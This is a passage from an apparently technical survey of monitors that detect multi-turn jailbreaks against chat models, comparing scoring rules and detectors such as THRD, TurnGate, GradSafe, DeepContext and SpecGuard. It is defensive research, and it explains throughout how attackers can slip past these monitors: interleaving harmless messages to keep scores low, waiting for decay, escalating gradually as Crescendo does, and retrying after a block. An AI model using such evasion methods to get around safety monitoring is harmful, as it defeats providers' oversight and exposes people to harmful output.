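S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

where x_t is the score of message t, k is an allowance for ordinary suspicion, and S starts at 0. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen level.

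If an attacker's messages all score 0.4, with k = 0.25 and an alarm threshold of 0.7, each message adds 0.15 to S. S rises from 0.15 to 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and then 0.75, which triggers the alarm at the fifth message. A monitor that compares each message's score with 0.7 would never raise an alarm.

The max(0, …) keeps the sum from falling below zero, so a user can't offset later suspicious messages by sending harmless ones first. Without this floor, ten harmless messages scoring 0.05 each would bring the sum to −2.0, and an attacker could then send 17 messages at 0.4 before the eighteenth raised the alarm. With the floor, S is still 0 after the harmless opening, and the fifth suspicious message raises the alarm as before. This is an advantage over Corll's formula, in which the same opening would dilute the share of matches. But harmless messages sent between suspicious ones still help the attacker.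 Each takes up to 0.2 off the sum, which more than cancels the 0.15 added by a suspicious message, so an attacker who alternates the two never gets near the alarm threshold.

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use this test in a trained detector that monitors conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They convert the risk scores to logits before adding them up, and they set k to the average logit of harmless conversations. They cite a 1986 proof by George Moustakides that the test has the shortest possible detection delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that scores are independent and follow one known distribution before the change and another after it. An attacker who adjusts each message after reading the last reply violates these assumptions, so the proof is a good reason to try the test but doesn't guarantee that it is the best one here.

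When Yan and colleagues removed the cumulative sum from their detector, the false positive rate on their main test collection rose from 7.9% to 13.8%, and recall rose from 88.7% to 93.8%. The alarm also came earlier, on average 1.49 messages before the model's first harmful reply, compared with 1.11 with the cumulative sum. In this system, accumulation mostly made the detector wait for more evidence, which reduced false alarms but let more attacks through, even though accumulation is often presented as a way to catch more attacks.

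### THRD: judging the message, the history and the reply

The rules so far add up scores that a classifier gave to one message at a time. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, put more of the work into the ratings themselves. Their defence needs no training, because it consists of instructions to a language model, which makes three judgements:

- It rates the current message from 1 (harmless) to 5.
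- It reads the conversation history and decides whether it shows malicious intent, looking for signs such as role-play set-ups, increasingly sensitive topics and steps that build on one another.
- In cases that already look doubtful, or late in the conversation, it decides whether the latest reply could help somebody do harm later. It makes this judgement after delivery, so the result affects only the next message.

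THRD then computes

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · H

where R is the rating of the current message, and H combines the most recent verdicts on history and reply. H is zero if both were clean. The factor in brackets falls from 1 to 0 as R rises from 1 to 5, so history matters most when the current message looks innocent. If F has not fallen over three consecutive messages, THRD adds a penalty. Up to 2.0 the model answers normally, between 2.0 and 3.5 it answers under safety instructions, and above 3.5 it refuses. After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in the conversation.

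Suppose H is 2 (an invented value) and no penalty applies. A message rated 3 would get a restricted answer in a clean conversation, but here F = 3 + 0.5 · 2 = 4, so THRD refuses. A message rated 1, such as a thank-you, gets F = 3 and would receive a restricted answer.

Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, against two automated attacks. X-Teaming uses several AI agents to plan and refine the attack together, and Tempest explores many branches of a conversation at once. For comparison, they applied PROACT and SAGE, two defences designed for single prompts, to each message separately. The harmful requests below come from HarmBench, and the harmless ones from XSTest, a set of questions that merely sound dangerous.

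| Model | Defence | X-Teaming success | Tempest success | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 100% | 84.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PROACT | 63.5% | 2.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SAGE | 86.2% | 4.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | THRD | 4.0% | 2.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 86.7% | 84.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | PROACT | 47.4% | 2.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | SAGE | 17.5% | 6.7% | 99.6% |
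| Llama 3 8B | THRD | 1.6% | 0.6% | 18.8% |

On 100 requests from another collection, AdvBench, neither attack succeeded more than 1.3% of the time against THRD. The models' scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics fell by no more than 1.5 points.

A defence hardly needs memory against Tempest, since PROACT stopped nearly all of these attacks by handling one message at a time. The evidence from X-Teaming supports using memory, because THRD first refused at the second message or later in 82% of the attacks on Qwen and 71% of those on Llama. When Ma and colleagues removed the history judgement from the Llama version, X-Teaming's success rose from 1.6% to 26.1%. It rose to 17.1% without the reply judgement and to 33.3% without both. Removing permanent refusal had less effect, raising success to 5.2%.

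The exact formula made little difference. Ma and colleagues tried seven versions, varying how much history counts and how the two verdicts combine, and attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against each. THRD probably works well because a language model rereads the conversation.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had much less success with signals that are easier to compute. They add up three signals with fixed weights: how far the topic has drifted from the start, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed, and whether its refusals are becoming rarer. On attacks and harmless conversations of equal length, the sum reached an *AUROC* of about 0.60. AUROC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, and guessing gives 0.5. The refusal signal used a list of keywords and agreed with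 a trained safety classifier on only 11.5% of the 200 messages checked. They keep the fixed sum only as a diagnostic aid and use a trained network for detection.

Rereading the history makes THRD slow. On a single consumer graphics card, it added about 15 seconds per message with Qwen and 22 with Llama, mostly for the history judgement, whereas Corll's formula takes microseconds. Faster hardware would shorten the delay, but the history grows with every message. At these speeds, THRD is closer to offline analysis than to real-time scoring. Ma and colleagues also concede that attackers who design their messages around THRD's instructions or scoring could do better than the two attacks they tested.

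### What long harmless conversations cost

A monitor with memory has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer conversation. For example, if a monitor remembers only the highest score so far, and each harmless message has an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 harmless messages is 39%.

Other rules have the same problem in different forms. In Corll's formula, the share of suspicious messages falls as a harmless conversation continues, but the highest score and the number of categories never do. Three stray matches from different categories, one of them worth 0.5, give a 100-message conversation a score of 0.81, and the monitor blocks a novelist who was only writing dialogue. The cumulative sum test handles stray matches well because it subtracts k at every message, but it can wrongly flag people whose normal work looks a little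 suspicious. If k is 0.25, a chemistry student whose messages average 0.3 gains an average of 0.05 per message and sets off the alarm at the fourteenth. If k is only the average harmless score, as in SafeDream, about half of harmless users could have steadily rising totals to some degree.

THRD's penalty applies to a flat series of scores as well as a rising one, so an uneventful conversation can trigger it. Since THRD never withdraws a refusal, one mistaken refusal ends the conversation. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too strict for a general-purpose chatbot. But their refusal rates come from single questions, so they don't measure how often a long harmless conversation would end this way.

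Test data can hide these problems. In CoSafe, a dataset that Mishra and colleagues examined, every gradual attack has three user messages and every direct attack has one, so counting messages is enough to tell them apart perfectly. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) reports nearly perfect detection from the path a conversation takes through a space of meanings, but attributes most of this success to including the number of messages. A detector that treats length as a sign of danger will do well in such tests but badly with customers who send many messages.

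Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, measured how large the difference can be. They applied a detector for single prompts to stretches of conversation of various lengths. The detector checks whether agreeing to a request would push the model's parameters in a direction typical of harmful requests. When they compared the 537 successful human jailbreaks published in 2024 with 183 harmless conversations written by an AI, the AUROC was 0.98. It was 0.76 when they instead used 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, chosen to match the attacks in length. A threshold set on the artificial conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones. The artificial conversations were both short and tidy, so this comparison doesn't show how much each property contributed to the gap.

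Giving the detector more text at once didn't solve the problem either. On Llama 3.1 8B, the detector separated attacks from real harmless conversations best when given single messages. It did worse with the full history, which Sheta and colleagues attribute to harmless text drowning out the suspicious part. On Qwen2.5-7B the order was reversed, but the detector did little better than guessing. They recommend thresholds that depend on conversation length.

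*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter statistical version of this idea called E-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues developed to tell successful model runs from failed ones. Applied to attacks, it would divide the probability of seeing the scores so far in an attack by the probability of seeing them in a harmless conversation, and raise an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α. With α = 0.01 the alarm level is 100, and the chance that a harmless conversation ever reaches it is at most 1%, whatever its length. The provider has to estimate both probabilities from examples, which weakens this guarantee. Unlike the cumulative sum test, the ratio also has no floor, so an attacker can push it far down with a long innocent opening, and later messages then have to raise it further to trigger the alarm.

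### Letting old evidence fade

The usual remedy is *decay*, which makes every score count for less as the conversation moves on. A simple version is

R_t = d · R_(t−1) + x_t

with d between 0 and 1. Suppose that the alarm is at 1.2. Without decay (d = 1), harmless messages that score 0.05 each reach it at the twenty-fourth message. With d = 0.8 their sum levels off at 0.25 and never does. An attacker whose messages score 0.4 sets off the alarm at the fifth message instead of the third. Decay forgives stray flags, then, at the price of a short delay, but it does little for the chemistry student, whose steady 0.3 would level off at 1.5 and cross the line at the eighth message.

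*DreamGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that rates each proposed action, applies decay by smoothing its scores with an exponential moving average, as Anthropic's system does with the probe's token scores. Corll's proof applies again because this is a weighted average rather than a sum, so a steady score of 0.5 never produces an average above 0.5. DreamGuard adds a second average over only the most recent scores so that a brief rise stays visible. But it can catch a persistent attacker only if its threshold is lower than that attacker's scores.

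An attacker can also wait for earlier scores to decay. With d = 0.8, ten harmless messages reduce an earlier score to 11% of its value. Sending them takes time, which may deter someone who retries the same request hundreds of times. The delay is a much weaker defence against decomposition, because the attacker keeps whatever the model has already revealed. Mishra and colleagues recommend letting their record of disclosed information decay in very long conversations, which keeps it focused on recent exposure, but they note that an attacker may be able to use the decay to stay below the alarm threshold. In the detective example, fifty messages of small talk would remove most of the accumulated score, but the reader would still know where six of the seven guests were at midnight.

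## When should a running conversation be stopped?

Suppose the reader in the detective example asks about the six innocent guests first. The sixth alibi then reveals the thief, because only one guest is left, so a monitor that waits until the seventh question acts too late. Ending the conversation at the fourth question would keep the thief's identity secret, but it would also cut off readers who only want to draw up a timeline of the evening.

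Let p_t be the monitor's estimate of the risk, given the conversation up to message t, and let θ be the threshold. The monitor stops at the first message where the estimate reaches the threshold:

t_stop = min { t : p_t ≥ θ }

If the estimates for the six questions are 0.02, 0.05, 0.2, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.4 ends the conversation at the fourth question and a threshold of 0.8 ends it at the sixth. None of the estimates reaches a threshold of 0.95, so the conversation continues and the reader gets the thief's name.

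The best threshold depends on what the two errors cost. Let B be the cost of refusing a legitimate user and M the cost of delivering the last missing piece to an attacker. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) · B, and delivering has an expected cost of p · M, so blocking is cheaper once

p ≥ B / (B + M)

If M is nine times B, the monitor should block at a risk of 10%.

In this calculation, p is the probability that this particular reply completes the harm, not the probability that the user has bad intentions. A monitor that uses the second probability will often stop the conversation too early. After four questions, the reader's aim may be fairly clear, but the fourth alibi still leaves three suspects, and the monitor can still block a later reply. Waiting adds little risk if the monitor will detect the decisive reply when it comes.

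### Finding the reply that completes the harm

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML) introduces TurnGate, a monitor built to find that reply. TurnGate reads the conversation so far, the new message and the model's finished but undelivered reply, then passes or blocks the reply. THRD, the defence by Ma and colleagues, also judges replies, but only after the user has received them.

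Shen and colleagues define the right moment to block as

t* = min { t : Suff(x_t, g) = 1 }

Here x_t is everything TurnGate reads at exchange t, and g is the attacker's objective. Suff equals 1 if the information in x_t would be enough for a capable person to achieve g. In a harmless conversation Suff never equals 1, so t* is infinite. The definition depends on the replies as well as the questions. If the chatbot answers the sixth question by saying that nobody remembers, the reader still has two suspects and the conversation has not reached t*.

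In real use TurnGate has no access to g, so it has to be trained on conversations labelled with t*. Shen and colleagues generated these with an automated attacker that tries several follow-up questions, continues from useful replies and backs out of refusals. After each reply, a language model judged whether the attacker now had enough, and the first sufficient reply was labelled t*. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rechecked the labels and confirmed that the conversation had not been sufficient one exchange earlier. The dataset covers chemistry and cybersecurity, with 400 harmful objectives and 400 harmless questions that use similar vocabulary. Each has 20 conversations, for a total of 16,000.

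The labels are estimates. A trained chemist needs fewer pieces of information than a beginner, so the same conversation can become dangerous earlier for the chemist. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and also acknowledge that another judge model might place t* elsewhere.

TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, trained first on the correct decision at each exchange and then by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards. It gains reward for passing replies before t*, the exchange at which it should block, and for blocking at t*. It loses reward for passing the reply at t* and for blocking anything in a harmless conversation. It also loses reward for blocking an attack too early, and this loss can shrink as the block gets closer to t*. In one version, the loss is proportional to 1 − t/t*, where t is the exchange at which TurnGate blocks. With t* = 6,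 it loses 0.33 units for blocking at the fourth exchange and 0.83 for blocking at the first.

The table compares TurnGate with other monitors on conversations that grew out of objectives and questions it had not seen in training.

| Monitor | Attacks stopped at t* | Attacks stopped earlier | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
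| Qwen3Guard | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reading messages and replies | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only user messages | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on whole-conversation labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 39.1% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 16.0% |
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the attacks in time, about half of them earlier than necessary. The model trained on whole-conversation labels stopped more attacks, 91.1%, but also interrupted 39.1% of harmless conversations. One would expect this from a monitor that has learned to recognise dangerous conversations but not when they become dangerous.

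Reinforcement learning reduced missed attacks by 20 percentage points. Exact stops account for about 7 of these points and early stops for the other 13, so TurnGate mostly became quicker to block attacks. Stopping a real attacker early does no harm, but Shen and colleagues count early stops as errors because a legitimate user could have held the same conversation up to that point. The risk of stopping legitimate users, which the last column measures more directly, hardly changed.

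Interrupting one harmless conversation in six would be too often for a general-purpose chatbot. But these harmless conversations were deliberately difficult. They covered sensitive subjects and used the vocabulary of the attacks. One asked about the sociology of cross-border drug trafficking. TurnGate let it finish, while three other monitors each interrupted it at a different message. The rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, but Shen and colleagues didn't measure it. The test attacks also came from only about 60 objectives, so the percentages are less certain than the number of conversations suggests.

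The results don't isolate the value of reading the reply. GPT-5.2 caught far more attacks when it read only the user's messages, though it also interrupted twice as many harmless conversations. All the trained monitors in the comparison read the reply, so TurnGate's advantage could come largely from its training labels. Reading the finished reply would also require a provider that displays replies word by word to hold back each one until TurnGate had checked it.

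### When the attacker can try another route

Shen and colleagues also let the automated attacker react to TurnGate. After a block, the attacker could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another path. It had up to five rounds, each with five attempts. It succeeded on 26% of objectives with one round and on just under 68% with five.

If every round had an independent 26% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within five rounds 78% of the time. TurnGate's measured rate is lower, which suggests that it protects some objectives consistently, but an attacker who can keep trying still succeeds most of the time. The closest competitor, a monitor that writes down the user's apparent intention and then judges it, let through about 77% at five rounds, so TurnGate's advantage at that point is modest. A stopping rule limits what an attacker can get from one conversation, but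 not how many conversations they can start.

The program that ran this attack had also generated the training data, and TurnGate reduced attack success by less against a different program. On other public test sets, it lowered the attack success rate in 10 of 12 categories. The rate for malware and hacking did not change, even though half the training data concerned cybersecurity. TurnGate still worked with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the replies in its training data came from GPT-5.2.

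Detecting attacks in a new subject was harder. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity version missed 41.2% of chemistry attacks, compared with 11.8% for the chemistry version. Misses more than doubled in the first case and more than tripled in the second, which is a larger decline than the "moderate" one Shen and colleagues describe. A provider worried about fraud should probably assume that it needs labelled fraud conversations.

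TurnGate can only deliver a reply or block it. An earlier system, described in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), or STREAM, warns the protected model instead. A separate moderator model, fine-tuned on human-annotated conversations, alerts the protected model when it finds malicious intent hidden across several messages, and the protected model then writes the reply. The paper reports that this reduced the attack success rate by 51.2% and left the protected models about as capable as before. A warning disturbs a legitimate user less than a refusal does, which lowers B and, by the formula above, lets the monitor act at a lower level of risk. However, the protected model may give a harmful answer despite the warning. *TRACE* (2026) also describes a system that reasons about the conversation at every user message, but this system then chooses an action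 to suit the inferred intent and writes the reply accordingly.

### What the user's messages alone reveal

A monitor that acts before the model starts to answer avoids the delay of checking finished replies, but it has less evidence. Sheta and colleagues, whose study of gradient-based detection found a large gap between artificial and real harmless conversations, also measured how much of the signal from a single prompt remains when an attacker spreads the request over several messages.

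Their detector, GradSafe, appends the word "Sure" to the user's text, as if the model were about to comply. It then computes the *gradient*, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients. The score is

S(x) = cos(∇L(x, "Sure"), g_unsafe)

where ∇L is the gradient for text x, restricted to parameters that matter for safety, and g_unsafe is the average gradient for a set of known harmful prompts. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

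To apply this to conversations, Sheta and colleagues scored the latest one, two, three or more user messages together, repeated this at every message, and kept the highest score. They also scored all the user's messages as one block. They compared the 537 human jailbreaks from 2024, and separately 149 successful Crescendo attacks, with the same 2,000 real conversations from WildChat. Crescendo is an automated method that begins with an innocent question and escalates by building on the model's replies. The protected model was Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing.

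| User messages scored together | Human attacks | Crescendo attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.301 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.316 |

At a false positive rate of 10%, scoring single messages still detected 51% of the human attacks, and scoring the whole history detected 32%. Scoring single messages worked better even in conversations with seven or more user messages, with an AUROC of 0.862 compared with 0.741 for the whole history. This is probably because many of these attacks contain at least one message that looks bad on its own. Forged instructions and unusual ways of framing a request were easier to detect than direct requests.

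GradSafe was almost useless for detecting the Crescendo attacks. Its AUROC of 0.305 means that a random attack scored lower than a random harmless conversation about 70% of the time. The attacker's questions were neutral and formal, while real users write about upsetting subjects, play roles and paste in odd text. The harmful material was mostly in the model's replies, which GradSafe doesn't take as input. The attacks had not been adapted to evade GradSafe.

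This problem also affects methods that don't use gradients. Llama Guard 3 reached an AUROC of only 0.139 on the Crescendo attacks when it scored the same user messages one at a time, without the replies. It is designed to read replies too, so this test reveals little about its normal performance, but it suggests that user messages alone are a poor basis for detecting a careful escalation. Sheta and colleagues also tried to improve GradSafe by subtracting the influence of the surrounding conversation, removing directions typical of harmless text, and building a new reference from whole conversations. All three changes did worse than the simple version.

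### Carrying a memory from message to message

A longer history could still help a detector that has learned which parts to keep. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) at Highflame, an AI security company, trained a small network to select those parts without rereading the conversation.

DeepContext first converts each user message into a list of numbers, e_t, with a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT. The encoder gives more weight to words that matter for recognising attacks. A *recurrent network*, which processes a sequence one item at a time, combines e_t with a memory, h_(t−1), left over from the previous messages. The memory has 2,048 numbers per layer, and the network updates them by

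h_t = (1 − z_t) · h_(t−1) + z_t · c_t

where c_t is a proposed new memory, and z_t controls how much of it replaces the old one. This resembles the moving averages used elsewhere, in which a fixed weight determines how quickly old evidence fades. Here the network computes a separate weight for each number in the memory, from the new message and from what the memory already contains.

As an invented example, suppose one of those numbers is 0.6 and the user writes "thanks". If the network sets z to 0.05 and c to 0, the number falls only to 0.57. If the next message continues a suspicious line of questioning, with z at 0.8 and c at 0.9, it rises to 0.83. A network that has learned such weights could keep its evidence through long stretches of small talk, whereas a fixed rate of decay would erase it.

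The last stage takes the memory and e_t as inputs and outputs p_t, the probability of harm. Because this stage receives e_t directly, an openly harmful message can trigger an alarm even at the start of a conversation.

Albrethsen and colleagues tested DeepContext on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations. It flagged 83% of the attacks and about 3.5% of the harmless conversations, for a precision of 86%. The best competitors on F1, a measure that combines recall and precision, were Llama Prompt Guard 2, with 60% recall and 76% precision, and Granite Guardian, with 57% recall and 83% precision. DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per message on either of two graphics cards and 474 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. DeepContext's memory stays the same size, so updating it takes no longer late in a conversation.

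Albrethsen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the recurrent memory, but their results don't establish this. DeepContext also did best on a set of single-message jailbreaks, where the memory is of no use, with an F1 of 0.98 compared with 0.88 for the runner-up. The message encoder alone may therefore explain much of the advantage. A third of the multi-message attacks came from collections that had also supplied training data, though they excluded the conversations used in the test. Comparing the system with and without its memory would have separated these explanations.

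One study found that three of four general language-model classifiers performed worse with the full conversation than with only the last five messages, and the fourth performed the same. Llama Guard 4's F1 was 0.51 with the last five messages and 0.42 with the full conversation. This agrees with Sheta and colleagues' finding on Llama that surrounding text can hide the suspicious part.

DeepContext raised its first alarm at message 4.24 on average in the attacks it caught, while the median attack had seven messages. Some of these alarms may have come too late, but the test data don't mark when each attack became harmful. The average also excludes missed attacks. Qwen3Guard had a lower average, 3.12, because it caught only 36% of the attacks, probably the obvious ones.

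### Stopping by written rules

TurnGate and DeepContext give a verdict without a reason. A reviewer who disagrees with the verdict can change the threshold or retrain the model, but can't correct the step that went wrong. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticises TurnGate and THRD for reducing a whole conversation to one score. It proposes separate checks on intent, context and consistency before the model answers, then a check on the reply. In *SpecGuard*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and write down which patterns of conversation are forbidden.

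SpecGuard describes each exchange with 15 yes-or-no facts. Six concern the user's message, such as whether it states a harmful objective or asks the model to continue. Seven concern the reply, such as whether it gives a procedure or effectively refuses. The other two connect the exchange with earlier ones. Ten rules then specify forbidden combinations, four within one exchange and six across two consecutive exchanges. One of the rules is

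F( harmful objective ∧ X( request to continue ∧ useful reply ) )

F means "at some point", X means "in the next exchange", and ∧ means "and". A useful reply contains substantive, specific help and doesn't refuse. Under every rule, an alarm requires the model to have given some help, so a harmful request alone can't trigger one.

The program checks this rule by moving between three states: searching, waiting and violation. Suppose the publisher has classed asking for the thief's name as a harmful objective. The reader asks who stole the painting, the chatbot refuses, and the state changes from searching to waiting. If the reader then asks the chatbot to finish its answer and the new reply names the thief, the state changes to violation and SpecGuard withholds the reply. If the reader asks about the wine cellar instead, the state returns to searching. The two facts about earlier exchanges help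 other rules connect exchanges that are further apart.

A SpecGuard alarm includes the rule, the exchanges involved and the words that established each fact. SpecGuard can run while the reply waits in a buffer before delivery, or afterwards on a stored conversation, and it gives the same result on the same text either way. An offline reviewer can therefore replay a real-time block and find its cause.

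Li, Chen and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 stored conversations from three sets. For each set, the table compares SpecGuard with the best of four open guard models, as measured by F1.

| Test set | SpecGuard recall | SpecGuard false positives | Best guard's recall | Best guard's false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 62.7% | 3.0% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 48.8% | 0.9% |
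| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% | 6.5% |

The guard models were at a disadvantage because they judged each exchange separately. A second test measured more directly what the conversation adds. With only its four single-exchange rules, SpecGuard would have caught about 97%, 88% and 80% of the positives in the three sets. The six rules that span exchanges caught the rest and caused only 20 more false alarms in total. Most of these conversations therefore contained at least one exchange that was recognisable on its own, and the sets include relatively few of the hardest cases.

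SpecGuard's main weakness is how it extracts facts from text. It uses 52 fixed text matchers, some for Chinese and some for English, and combines their findings before applying its rules. Li, Chen and colleagues prove that the program enforces the written rules exactly if the facts are correct. They also generated 5,000 artificial sequences of facts and successfully replayed all 1,652 explanations for the resulting alarms. Neither result helps if a paraphrase gets past the matchers. Corll's phrase matching has the same weakness, although SpecGuard can also use evidence from the reply. TurnGate and DeepContext can in principle recognise wording that nobody anticipated, but they provide no comparable guarantee about how they reach a verdict.

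The attackers in the test conversations couldn't react to SpecGuard, so its high recall is weak evidence of how well it would detect attackers who adapt to it. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help attackers avoid them, but argue that being able to inspect and revise the rules helps defenders more.

SpecGuard also handles repeated attempts poorly when it runs in real time. After it withholds a reply, it restores the state from before that exchange. The attacker can then try another variant as though the blocked attempt had never happened, unless the provider counts alarms separately. A provider could easily fix this by combining the rules with one of the running scores described earlier.

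### Which results can be compared?

TurnGate stopped 82% of attacks and DeepContext flagged 83%, but they were tested on different collections of conversations, so the similar figures don't show that they perform equally well. Both studies also tested Qwen3Guard. It caught 36% of the attacks in DeepContext's collection, with a false positive rate of about 2%, but only 21% in TurnGate's, with a false positive rate of 13.7%. This suggests that TurnGate's test was probably harder, both for detecting attacks and for recognizing harmless conversations. The comparison is approximate because the two studies may have set up Qwen3Guard differently.

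SpecGuard's figures are higher than those of TurnGate and DeepContext, but it shares no test set with either. Li, Chen and colleagues used part of TurnGate's training collection to develop their text matchers but did not report a result on its test conversations. They list published results for SafeDream, the detector that adds up risk scores with the cumulative sum test. On SafeMTData, SafeDream had a recall of 89.7% and a false positive rate of 8.0%, compared with 90.7% and 3.6% for SpecGuard. They rightly present this comparison as context, since the two evaluations followed different procedures.

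Speed is also hard to compare. SpecGuard averaged 13.8 milliseconds per exchange on an Apple M4 processor, but four processes ran in parallel, so a single exchange takes longer. DeepContext takes 19 milliseconds to process one message on a graphics card. Albrethsen and colleagues give two very different times for Granite Guardian, 125 milliseconds in their table and 1,430 in their discussion, so their claims about how much faster DeepContext is than its competitors need checking.

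There is less evidence on timing than on detection. Of these three systems, only TurnGate has a test that marks the reply at which each attack succeeds, and it stopped the conversation at exactly that reply in 41% of cases. The other two could be run on the same conversations to find out whether a recurrent memory or a set of written rules would stop an attack at a better moment than TurnGate does.

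## What does offline analysis of full histories add?

A real-time monitor has to decide before a user's purpose is clear. Suppose the reader in the detective example has asked six questions and learned where six of the seven guests were at midnight, and the monitor estimates a 30% chance of an attack. The next message could change how those same six questions are interpreted. The reader might announce a plan to post the thief's name in the reviews, or might ask for the alibis as a timetable for a book club. If attackers are 20 times as likely as ordinary readers to send the first message, the odds of an attack rise from 3:7 to 60:7, a probability of about 90%. If ordinary readers are 20 times as likely as attackers to send the second, the probability falls to about 2%.

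Just before a harmful reply goes out, a real-time monitor that rereads the whole conversation has the same evidence as an offline one. Offline analysis adds only what happens afterwards, such as a follow-up question, a complaint that one step didn't work, or an attempt to combine the earlier answers.

The other advantages are practical. With no user waiting, the provider can use a monitor as slow as THRD or have a person review the session. A flag can also put the session in a queue for a second check, which may dismiss the flag without the user noticing. In the cost formula for blocking, B then becomes the loss from a needless review. This is usually much smaller than the loss from refusing a legitimate user, so the provider can act on weaker suspicions.

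### Reading a conversation in both directions

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that classifies whole conversations. The researchers work for Zscaler, which sells security services, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

Their design reduces the computation needed to read long texts. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, compares every token with every other token, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, which makes about 37.7 million pairs in every layer. If the network processes each message separately, there are 24 · 256², or about 1.6 million pairs.

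The detector therefore works in two stages. An encoder reads each message on its own, along with a marker for whether the user or the model wrote it, and condenses it into a summary of 768 numbers. A second network with four layers then reads all the summaries in order. In simplified form, each layer updates the summary s_i of message i by

s_i(new) = s_i + Σ_j α_ij · v_j

Here v_j is computed from the summary of message j, and α_ij sets how much message j matters for interpreting message i. The sum runs over all messages, including those after message i, so Hu and colleagues' network can use the seventh question about midnight to reinterpret the first. A model that writes text has to set the weights for later words to zero, because those words don't exist yet.

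A summary can omit a telling phrase, so each layer can also access the individual tokens of every message. Finally, the network combines everything into one probability and flags the conversation if that probability exceeds 0.5.

Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 14,038 conversations, of which 8,182 were harmless and 5,856 were jailbreaks.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | False positive rate |
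|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' detector | 92.1% | 95.9% | 0.939 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 0.869 | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 91.7% | 0.768 | 4.3% |
| Same encoder, summaries averaged | 75.6% | 92.1% | 0.830 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages only | 36.2% | 88.5% | 0.514 | 3.4% |

The most informative comparison is with the version that averages the message summaries, which had 16.5 points lower recall. Both use the same encoder, so the difference comes from the second network, which can weigh the messages differently and relate them to one another. When Hu and colleagues removed access to individual tokens, recall fell only slightly, to 90.8%, but the false positive rate rose to 5.1%, so token access mostly helped the detector avoid flagging harmless conversations.

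The lead over Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.07 in F1, is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues trained their detector, but not Claude, on 98,626 conversations that covered much the same attack strategies as the test. Several public collections also supplied harmless conversations for both the training and test sets. They removed duplicates carefully, but calling the test out-of-distribution seems too strong. They also tried networks of one to five layers on the test set itself and reported the best, though recall varied by only about two points.

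The study doesn't measure the benefit of hindsight separately either, because it doesn't include a version of the network that processes each turn using only what came before it. The detector doesn't use the model's last reply, so a provider could run it before delivering that reply. Hu and colleagues define such an early warning mathematically but don't report how early it would come. Their results support analyzing the whole conversation closely more than they support waiting until it ends.

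The detector reads only the last 24 messages of a conversation, counting both the user's and the model's, and only the first 256 tokens of each, or roughly 190 words. Messages in the test averaged about 210 tokens, so the detector probably cut off many of the longer replies. If the reader puts two exchanges of small talk between each pair of questions about the guests, the seven questions stretch over 38 messages, and the detector reads only the last four questions. An offline system has time to read more, so a provider that used the design for stored conversations could raise both limits, though this would take more computing.

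### Summaries that people can read

A reviewer can't tell from a probability what happened in a conversation, and a detector trained on known attacks may miss new kinds of misuse. Anthropic has addressed both problems by having language models write summaries.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for finding patterns across very large numbers of conversations. A model first extracts facts from each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details. The tool then converts the topic descriptions into lists of numbers so it can group similar conversations. Another model writes a title and short summary for each group, and the tool arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can browse from broad subjects to narrow ones. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

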